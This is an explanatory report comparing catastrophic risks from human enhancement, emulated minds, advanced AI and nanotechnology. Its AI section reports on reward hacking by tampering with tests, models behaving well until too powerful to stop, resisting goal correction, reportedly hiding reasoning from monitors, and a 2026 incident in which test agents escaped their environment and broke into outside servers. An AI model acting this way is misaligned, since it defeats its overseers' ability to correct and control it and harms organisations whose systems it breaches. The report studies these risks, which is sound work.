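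In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend an argument they first published in 2008. They claim that doing great harm is easier than doing equally great good. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which gives more and more people the means of mass killing. A huge population is bound to include a few people who want to use them, unless humanity as a whole becomes more moral. Persson and Savulescu conclude that scientific progress makes the world worse in at least one respect until there is an effective way to improve people's morals, and that cognitive enhancement adds to the problem.

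They use the everyday example of driving to show how easy it is to do harm. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save that many. A life depends on many conditions at once, so removing one can end it, while saving a person once does not secure the rest of their life. They call the extreme case ultimate harm, which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. Nobody can provide an equally large benefit, because that would require guaranteeing that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

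Persson and Savulescu suggest that perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. If one million people had it, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in any year, the risk would be 0.1% a year and nearly 10% over a century. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance, the risk would be nearly 10% every year. Cutting the number of people with this power by 90% would reduce the risk about as much as making each person 90% less likely to use it, and would not require changing anyone's morals.

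In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) rejects the claim that doing harm is easier than doing good. He argues that a vaccine can save lives permanently, and that if a madman could destroy the world in an instant, someone else could save it just as quickly by killing him. He adds that stupid or incompetent people with access to terrible weapons are dangerous too. He thinks cognitive enhancement is the best defence against disaster and that moral enhancement would have to consist largely of it.

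Persson and Savulescu reply that the World Health Organization needed a ten-year campaign covering every country to eradicate smallpox, whereas a deliberate release could kill on the same scale much faster. Killing the madman would protect the world only until another appeared. Their argument is the stronger one, but they concede that incompetence and negligence are also dangerous, and say they focused on wickedness because they wanted to make a case for moral enhancement. This concession weakens the case against cognitive enhancement, since cleverer people might have fewer accidents even if they also had better weapons.

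Harris thought Persson and Savulescu wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement was perfected. They deny this, because they think faster science may be needed to find ways of improving morals in time. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, use the same point to argue against any policy of waiting, since it would delay moral enhancement too. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, describes a proposal by Adam Carter and Emma Gordon to judge each enhancement without first classing it as moral or cognitive, since the two are closely connected. Apart from Harris's misunderstanding, the two sides differ mostly over how much research should go into moral enhancement and whether it could work.

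*The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) describes moral enhancement as strengthening altruism and the sense of justice through education, drugs, genetics or changes to the brain. For most of their history, humans lived in small groups with simple tools. People sympathise easily with family and neighbours, but much less with strangers or future generations.

Research on treatments has barely begun. One candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray, which increases trust and generosity. But in experiments, people who took it were significantly more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race to save a group than someone of their own race. A drug that mainly strengthened loyalty to one's own group could make wars worse.

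Harris also objects that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even when their decisions are fully caused, then someone whom a drug has made reliably good is as free as a naturally virtuous person. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully causes our decisions, they argue, then no drug could fully cause them either. This is a fair reply when people choose the drug, but a weaker one when a government imposes it, because those people have lost political freedom whichever theory is right.

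The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) raises a more practical difficulty. If people are as morally flawed as the argument for moral enhancement assumes, the flaws of those who design a worldwide programme to improve everyone would influence its rules. Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem and accept that it cannot be eliminated. They expect the programme to become safer as the people running it become more moral, but only if the early stages don't go badly wrong. The programme would also have to reach the few people who want to commit mass murder, who are the least likely to volunteer.

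A catastrophe of this kind could be global and irreversible, but its direct cause would be a weapon. Enhancement would contribute only by making the weapon available sooner or easier to use. Universities also speed up science, and they affect far more people than embryo selection will for decades. The argument is therefore a fairly weak reason to delay cognitive enhancement, though it is a good reason to keep dangerous weapons out of people's hands.

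### War between enhanced and unenhanced people

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argue in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that enhancement could also divide humanity into groups that try to destroy each other. They start from the idea that human rights depend on everyone belonging to one species. In their view, cloning and inheritable genetic changes could create a new species, or "posthumans", who would probably see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people might attack first out of fear. Annas and his colleagues therefore regard species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

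Annas and colleagues proposed an international treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, under which countries would outlaw any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned or intentionally modified embryo. Supporters of a change would have to show that it was more likely to help than harm, and only a body representing everyone on Earth could decide to alter the species. Annas and colleagues allow that such techniques might be justified in an extraordinary emergency, such as a catastrophe that left everyone sterile.

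The political theorist Francis Fukuyama believes that people's equal moral status rests on an essential human quality, which he calls Factor X, and that giving up this idea would be very dangerous. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, interprets this as a fear that infants, disabled people or the unenhanced would lose some of their present moral status if enhanced people appeared. He replies that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and could extend it to posthumans without taking it from anyone else.

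Bostrom also doubts that there would be two distinct groups. He expects people with different enhancements to form a continuous range that overlaps with the range of unenhanced people. Laws and institutions already stop people of very unequal ability from killing or enslaving one another. The tallest 90% of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest 10%, but they do not.

The comparison with height is weak, because tall people do not think of themselves as a group and would have little advantage in a war. The point about overlap is much stronger. At 5 points per generation, a group whose members all used embryo selection and had children only with each other would need three generations, or 75 to 90 years, to move 15 points ahead. Even then, about one unenhanced person in six would score above the group's average. A child with only one parent from the group would inherit about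 half of its genetic lead, so marriages outside the group would keep blurring the boundary. Only much larger gains, such as those from repeated selection in the laboratory, could create a sharp division within a generation or two.

People do not need a real biological difference to commit genocide, however. Persson and Savulescu mention the genocides in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. A government could persecute people for being enhanced, or for not being enhanced, even if the treatments hardly worked. Enhancement would then be one more social division among many, and the most likely result would be persecution in particular countries.

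A worldwide war of extermination is less plausible, and whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on who won. If enhanced people killed everyone else and then flourished, the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life might survive, so under Bostrom's definition the war would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Annas and colleagues want to protect the human species, so for them it would be the worst possible outcome.

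### Inherited mistakes

Enhancement could also do harm by accident. Editing might damage the wrong gene, or the intended change might cause an illness that appears only late in life, after the person has had children. If many parents made the same choices, people might become so genetically alike that one disease could kill a large share of them.

He Jiankui's experiment illustrates the problem of trade-offs. It aimed to disable the gene CCR5, which encodes a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. People born without a working copy are resistant to most HIV, but they have a higher risk of illness if they catch West Nile virus. If a whole population had the same edit, it would be safer from HIV but more vulnerable to West Nile virus.

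A harmful variant would not normally spread through the species by itself. In a stable population, a carrier has two children on average and passes the variant to one of them, so the number of carriers stays roughly the same. That number falls if the variant prevents people from having children. Even if the number of carriers grew by 10% every generation, the variant would take about 72 generations, or 1,800 years, to become a thousand times as common.

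Clinics could spread a mistake much faster by making the same edit in millions of embryos. But the edit would endanger the whole species only if nearly everyone adopted it before anyone noticed the harm. Otherwise the unedited population would survive, and doctors could screen for the mistake or perhaps reverse it. Embryo selection reduces diversity even more slowly, because parents choose among variants they already carry.

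Bostrom thought a gradual loss of human fertility was too improbable to list among the likely causes of extinction. Humanity might also slowly evolve to be less intelligent if cleverer people had fewer children, but he thought other developments would make the question irrelevant before evolution had much effect. Inherited mistakes could cause great suffering in many families, but they would take generations to become a global problem, and people would have a good chance of correcting them.

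### A takeover by one emulated mind

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain. Bostrom considered what might happen if researchers achieved this before they built AI with human-level intelligence. An emulated person would be easier to enhance than a biological one, because engineers could run the program faster, give it more computing power or improve its design. At some point, this person might become clever enough to find further improvements alone, and each improvement would make the next one easier. If this happened suddenly, one mind could become vastly more intelligent than everyone else, invent powerful new technologies and stop anyone else from being uploaded.

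Bostrom gives the example of an upload that experiences a year in one hour. It would have 40 years to think while everyone else worked a 40-hour week. The world might then reflect the wishes of one selfish person forever.

A newly emulated person would begin with ordinary human intelligence, on a computer that somebody else owned and could switch off. Other laboratories might produce emulations soon afterwards. A takeover would therefore require very rapid self-improvement, a long enough lead and a person who wanted to rule. Bostrom argues that anyone who creates such a powerful being would have a duty to ensure it was humane and free of psychopathic tendencies. Choosing a decent person to emulate would help, but they might not remain decent after repeated changes to their own mind.

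Brain emulation is also a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone does not show how to make a working copy. AI research has moved much faster than brain emulation, so Bostrom's assumption that uploads would arrive first now looks doubtful. A takeover could be global and permanent, but there is little basis for expecting one in the next few decades.

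### Competition among many minds

Even if no emulated mind seized power, competition among many of them could gradually eliminate what people value. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary whimper, and sets it out in eleven steps:

1. Evolution does not always lead from simple life to more complex life. It did produce human beings, but only observers like us could notice that, so this one case is weak evidence.
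2. Human evolution has not stopped. It is hard to see because it takes many generations.
3. It is slow mainly because people reproduce slowly, with at least about 15 years between generations.
4. Emulated minds and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also redesign themselves in advance, without waiting to be outcompeted.
5. The activities that people value may not be the most productive ones. Anyone who spends resources on "hobbies" would be at a disadvantage.
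6. Being outcompeted can mean having a smaller and smaller share of all resources, or having less and less until nothing is left.
7. If property rights were almost perfect, hobbyists would lose only their share, though the waste of potential might still be enormous.
8. If property rights were weaker, hobbyists could become extinct.
9. The only solution may be to direct evolution deliberately, for instance by taxing those who have no hobbies.
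10. This would work only if every society took part, because any that refused would eventually outcompete the others. It may therefore require a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level.
11. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, but nobody knows whether one will form. Without one, evolution may eliminate what people value.

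A small difference in growth rates can have a large effect over time. Suppose that hobbyists and non-hobbyists begin with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grows by 2% a year while the others' grows by 3%. After 100 years the hobbyists would own about 27% of the total. After 500 years they would own less than 1%, though they would be about 20,000 times richer than when they started. Whether this counts as a disaster depends on whether the others leave the hobbyists' property alone, and on how valuable the rest of the world is.

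Bostrom gives a mild present-day example of this kind of selection. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman, and their numbers have grown even though many members leave. Emulated minds could multiply much faster. Since they could make unlimited copies of themselves, their population might quickly outgrow the available resources unless somebody restricted copying.

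The fifth step is the most uncertain. Play evolved in humans because it was useful, and curiosity or friendship might remain useful to very advanced minds. Bostrom accepts that play evolved this way, but sees no guarantee that the most productive future activities will be valuable, or even conscious. He calls the whole argument a suggestive narrative rather than a rigorous proof. The argument also assumes minds that can copy or redesign themselves, since biological enhancement would change people too slowly for this kind of competition.

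The process could take a very long time to finish, but Bostrom thinks it matters today because it could be difficult or impossible to stop once started. He mentions a race to colonise space as a related danger. The winners might be those who spent everything they had on sending out more probes, leaving nothing for the purposes that made colonisation worthwhile.

### Tyranny without revolt

A singleton might prevent this kind of competition, but it could also become a permanent tyranny. In the past, a country that stopped developing was eventually overtaken by others, which could invade it or force it to reform. Bostrom points out that a singleton would have no outside competitors, and that new methods of surveillance and law enforcement might protect it from revolt.

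Human enhancement could also help a government prevent political change. A government that controlled personality-changing drugs could make its subjects content or uninterested in politics. Bostrom gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the well-known example of a world government that blocks progress and makes itself stable. Longer lives for rulers could also prolong tyrannies, which have often ended or softened when a ruler died.

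The bioethicist Leon Kass fears that mastery of human nature would inevitably lead to "drug-induced contentment" and mediocrity. Bostrom replies that the characters in Huxley's *Brave New World* are not enhanced, because their society deliberately stunts most people's intelligence and independence. He thinks the best protection is to defend people's freedom to choose which enhancements to use. This is a good answer to Kass's claim that the outcome is inevitable, but it helps less against a ruler who has already taken that freedom away and can use the same drugs for a different purpose.

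Such a tyranny would need a government that controlled the whole world, treatments that worked reliably on nearly everyone, and rulers who never changed their minds or turned on one another. No existing drug comes close to giving a government such control. Surveillance is much more advanced, and might be enough to keep a regime in power without any enhancement. But of the enhancement catastrophes that could be both global and permanent, this tyranny could plausibly come first, because it needs neither emulated minds nor generations of genetic change.

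A permanent tyranny could also grow out of a well-intentioned programme. Persson and Savulescu think that imposing moral enhancement without consent might be justified, especially on children, and compare it to upbringing and criminal law. But a worldwide programme that treated every child would give whoever controlled it much of what they would need to establish such a tyranny. People can reject their upbringing or repeal laws, but they might never want to reverse a treatment that had changed their desires.

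## How could advanced AI cause a catastrophe, and how close is it?

An advanced AI system could plan and act for long periods without instructions, so it could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, whereas a nanofactory would make only what somebody told it to make. People could also use AI to kill on a large scale or to take power permanently, and competition could push developers into releasing systems they do not understand. AI is much closer to the form people fear than human enhancement or molecular nanotechnology is, and developers already use it to help build its successors.

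### A system with the wrong goals

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) think an AI's indifference to people is a more plausible danger than a rebellion by resentful robots, which they dismiss as science fiction. People need energy, land and raw materials to survive, and a very capable system could use the same resources for almost any large goal. If it diverted the world's energy to such a goal, people would probably die, even if the system had no hostility toward them.

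A system could end up with such a goal without anyone choosing it, because developers do not write a modern system's goals line by line. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. A system rewarded for writing programs that pass tests may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing good programs. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes a similar worry among researchers that a model could learn to get round safety restrictions if this raised its score. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

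Testing may not reveal the mistake. A system that understood its situation could behave well until it was too powerful to stop, because its developers would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Yudkowsky and colleagues also argue that a capable system would protect its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They find this hopeful, since an AI with good goals would keep them while it improved itself. But an AI with bad goals would have the same reason to resist attempts to correct them.

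The argument needs four premises:

1. Capability: the system can plan and act well enough to overcome human opposition.
2. Mistaken goals: it consistently pursues something that conflicts with people's survival or freedom.
3. Opportunity: it can reach the computers, money, machines or helpers that it would need.
4. Failure to correct: people do not notice the problem in time, or notice it and cannot stop the system.

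All four conditions must hold for a catastrophe to happen. A highly intelligent system with bad goals would do little harm on an isolated computer, and developers could switch off a connected one if they noticed the problem early enough.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, lack a good understanding of the physical world and will not lead to human-level intelligence. He expects machines to reach that level by other methods, so his objection is more about when the danger could arise than whether it could. He has also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that humans acquired this wish by evolving as social animals.

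Yudkowsky and colleagues can accept that point, because their argument only requires an AI to have a goal that more resources would help it achieve. But LeCun's objection exposes a weakness in their argument. A system that learns to finish a limited task and then stop may have no use for the world's energy, and nobody has shown that training normally produces goals without limits.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that language models reason reliably in situations unlike those in their training, and he disputes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has general intelligence. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, give his view some support. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with specialised software around it, but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. Even the lower score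 is far above the roughly 0.5% that the best model achieved when the benchmark appeared in March. An unreliable AI is less likely to succeed at a long, secret plan but more likely to cause accidents, and Marcus himself has warned that unreliable systems can do serious harm.

### Deliberate mass harm

Someone who wants to kill many people needs a method, the skill to carry it out, the materials, and enough time before anyone intervenes. Few people have all of these. An AI system could supply expertise that used to take years of training, which would bring the world closer to the weapons Joy feared, those that require only knowledge. More people could then do great harm, and by Persson and Savulescu's reasoning this raises the risk even if nobody becomes more wicked.

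Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This protection is weaker for models that anyone can download, because users can remove it and nobody can recall the copies. Someone who stole a company's private model could also remove its protection.

AI does not supply laboratories or materials, so anyone planning a poisoning or a biological attack would still face practical obstacles. A cyberattack faces fewer obstacles because it can consist entirely of software. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses, and they can often repair a program within days, but protecting billions of people from a new disease takes much longer. A cyberattack on power or water supplies could be a global disaster, but an engineered pandemic is the more plausible way for AI misuse to threaten humanity's whole future.

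### A small group that takes power

A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will keep records and workers who will pay taxes, and regimes have fallen when enough of these people refused. If AI systems and robots did this work, the dictator could ignore such refusals. The same systems could watch everyone for signs of resistance, and might keep doing so after the dictator died.

The takeover could begin in a company or a government department. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 if AI keeps improving under human direction. It lists authoritarian surveillance and manipulation campaigns aimed at individuals among the dangers of that future. A group of 100 people could act in secret much more easily than an army.

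It would also need a lead over its rivals. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a rival, and AI then doubles the developer's rate of progress but not the rival's. After a year, the developer's lead would equal 15 months of progress at the old rate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power this way.

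For now, such a group would need other people to make its chips, supply its electricity and maintain its buildings, and any of them could cut it off. There are also few robots that could replace soldiers. A seizure of power is therefore more plausible if the group already controls a state, because a government can command supplies and forces that a company would have to buy. This would be the permanent tyranny that Bostrom feared, but with AI rather than drugs controlling the population.

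### Competition among developers

A developer that spends six extra months on testing may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 of an arms race in which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. Every developer could prefer a slower pace and still hurry, because slowing down alone would give the lead to a competitor.

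The pressure also affects how people supervise AI. The Decoder reports that human review of computer code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company can speed up review by letting AI systems check each other's work, but then fewer people understand what the systems are doing. Once hospitals or power companies rely on such systems, removing them would be expensive even if someone found a serious fault. A catastrophe could then happen because many systems fail in the same way at once, or because people gradually lose control without anyone choosing it.

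The newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026. The day before, critics published a statement about the risks the company was taking, and it has since gained more than 1,000 signatories. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and publishes the newsletter, so this account is not neutral.

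Competition does not always stop companies from holding back a model over safety concerns. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in late November the leaders of both companies pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. The best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved after internal tests in which, according to press reports, it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do. However, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, only weeks after the planned release, and outsiders have little basis for judging how much safer it is.

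### Can AI speed up its own development?

All four routes would become more dangerous if AI progress suddenly accelerated, because people would have less time to notice problems and fix them. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that if a machine became cleverer than any human, it could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and colleagues recognise that each improvement makes AI better at finding further improvements, but that later ones are harder to find because the easiest come first.

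Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1

where r is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point of capability, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

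Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Past models suggest that c is about 6.5. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, the switch would have had to make Anthropic's researchers at least 15% more productive.

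Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points of progress since early 2025, this comes to 9% a point. They say the fourfold claim is very likely too high, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period. But they also think the benefit of each point has been rising.

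Newer figures show that the estimate is fragile. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best unreleased model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the same 16 points, that gain would be about 17% a point, just above the threshold. The newer model presumably scores higher, which would spread the gain over more points and lower the gain per point. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, and faster work on some tasks does not speed up a whole research programme by the same amount.

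Measurements from inside Anthropic are more direct. The company reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the report was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible.

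METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

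The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the size of the speed-up was hard to state exactly.

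OpenAI's evidence suggests a smaller change. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says the company's version of the same index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024, though the two figures cover overlapping periods and different sets of models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding system, and one credited the system with key insights.

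Even a true doubling would not prove that the acceleration can sustain itself. A new tool can double a laboratory's speed once and then add little more. Research may also need experiments that use scarce computing power, or data that better code cannot replace. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive, because adding more AI agents to a problem also adds waste and repetition. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reading. The feedback is real and appears to be growing, but nobody outside the companies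 can tell how close it is to the threshold.

### How long a task can AI do?

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long people take to complete the task, and the tasks are mostly in programming. The horizon has been doubling about every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest that METR could then measure.

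If the trend continued from 16 hours, the horizon would reach 128 hours (about three working weeks) after one year and 1,024 hours (about six months of work) after two. A system that could do six months of research on its own would come much closer to meeting the capability premise.

But these tasks suit AI unusually well, since a computer can check most of the answers and developers can use the same kind of check to train their models. Research often also requires choosing a promising question or deciding whether a surprising result matters. In November, METR published results from longer, more open-ended tasks. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even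 so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly.

Results from ordinary work are less impressive than the time horizon suggests. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed without help 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which these agents succeed half the time is therefore probably under four hours, far short of 16. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise in completion rates may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand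 over, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers, but much weaker evidence that it won't soon, since OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

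### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known incident happened in July, when OpenAI gave an experimental model an almost impossible task to test how well it could find security weaknesses. According to Inc. Russia, the model's agents left their isolated test environment and broke into servers belonging to other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how they would be scored on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of test conditions, the model's persistence and the way the agents interacted.

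California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents in which its agents left test environments or entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says all the large developers face similar risks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The two counts probably differ because they include different things, so neither is a good measure of danger.

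The July break-in is good evidence for weak versions of two premises, because the agents pursued a goal in a way their developers had not intended and found an opportunity to act outside the test. It also shows that correction can be slow, since the company took days to recognise what its systems had done. Researchers had discussed this kind of behaviour for years, but in this case it affected real organisations.

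The step from this to extinction is still very large. The agents were apparently trying to do well in a test, not following a lasting plan to gain power over people. They broke into computers, but showed no ability to run an economy without humans or defeat a government. OpenAI has since added ways to stop dangerous tasks and a 24-hour response system. Some unreleased models reportedly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, which would be more worrying if confirmed because it would make the models harder to correct. But Business Standard attributes these reports to Axios's unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot check them.

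METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### When might it arrive?

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different things. The earliest dates usually refer to AI that can do AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, imagined systems as good as the best human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligence around the end of that year. The project presented it as one plausible future rather than a firm prediction. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own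 successor without human help. In its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set itself the less demanding target of an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much broader definition for the expert panel whose results it published in June 2026. Under that definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also asked superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

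| Forecast | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | Superintelligence | Around the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | AI that can build its own successor alone | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Superforecasters | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if it arrives before 2100) |
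| Expert panel | The same | 2050 (median, if it arrives before 2100) |

The condition in the last two rows makes the dates look earlier than they are. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and half of that falls before 2050, so their answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by then. The broad definition, however, makes the dates later, because an AI system could transform research or cause a catastrophe long before it was better than the best lawyers, teachers and accountants.

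Both groups could be wrong. Clark and OpenAI have money and reputations at stake in rapid progress, but they can also see unreleased models. Panels of experts cannot, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Well-informed forecasters have also underestimated it this year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

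AI that can do most AI research could arrive before 2030. This is far from certain, but plausible enough to plan for. Nanofactories, and genetic enhancement strong enough to divide humanity, are not plausible enough by then to plan for in the same way, though such AI might make both arrive sooner.

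## Which features make one technology more dangerous than another?

AI could arrive decades before nanofactories or strong genetic enhancement, but arriving early does not by itself make a technology dangerous. The table compares what each technology could do if someone built the powerful form that people expect, regardless of how likely that is.

| Feature | Human enhancement | Molecular nanotechnology | Advanced AI |
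|---|---|---|---|
| Largest plausible harm | Permanent tyranny, because drugs could make people accept it | Extinction, because weapons or replicators could reach everyone | Extinction or permanent tyranny, because AI could overpower people or replace a ruler's helpers |
| Time from first use to global effect | Generations for genes, less for drugs or emulated minds | Days to months, because factories and replicators multiply until power or heat limits them | Hours for software attacks, longer for harm that needs laboratories or machines |
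| Usual cause of harm | A ruler or competition, since inherited mistakes spread slowly | An attacker or an arms race, since industry has no use for free-living replicators | An attacker, an accident, a race or the system's own plans |
| Materials and plant | Clinics and laboratories, many of which already exist | Common elements and electricity, once someone has the first factory | Large data centres for training, far less for running a copied model |
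| Ease of spread | Low, because clinics treat one person at a time | High for unrestricted factories, which can build more factories | Very high once people can download a model |
| Can defence keep up? | Probably, because doctors have time to find mistakes | Disputed | Disputed, and different for software and disease |
| Advance warning | Decades for genetic change | Probably years, unless a government works in secret | Perhaps months, because tests can miss dangerous abilities |
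| Reversibility | Fairly good for genes, poor for a tyranny | Poor, because nobody could restore a destroyed biosphere | Good for a model its developer still controls, poor for a published one |

### Does nanotechnology favour attack?

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely sudden cause of extinction, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He was concerned partly because a destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to develop than an effective defence. An attacker would need one working design and could release it anywhere, while defenders would need protective machines all over the world. He expected a period of vulnerability during which people would have to keep the technology from anyone who might misuse it.

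The physicist Michael Nielsen also thinks grey goo could plausibly be easy to make and hard to stop (*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, 2024). He points out that something like it has happened at least twice, when life began and when early microbes filled the air with oxygen. These cases show that self-copying things can transform a planet. But the oxygen took millions of years to build up, which fits Freitas's view that defenders would have time to respond to replicators that simply eat everything. Bostrom's argument still holds for the kind of planned attack Freitas described, unless defenders have built their own machines first.

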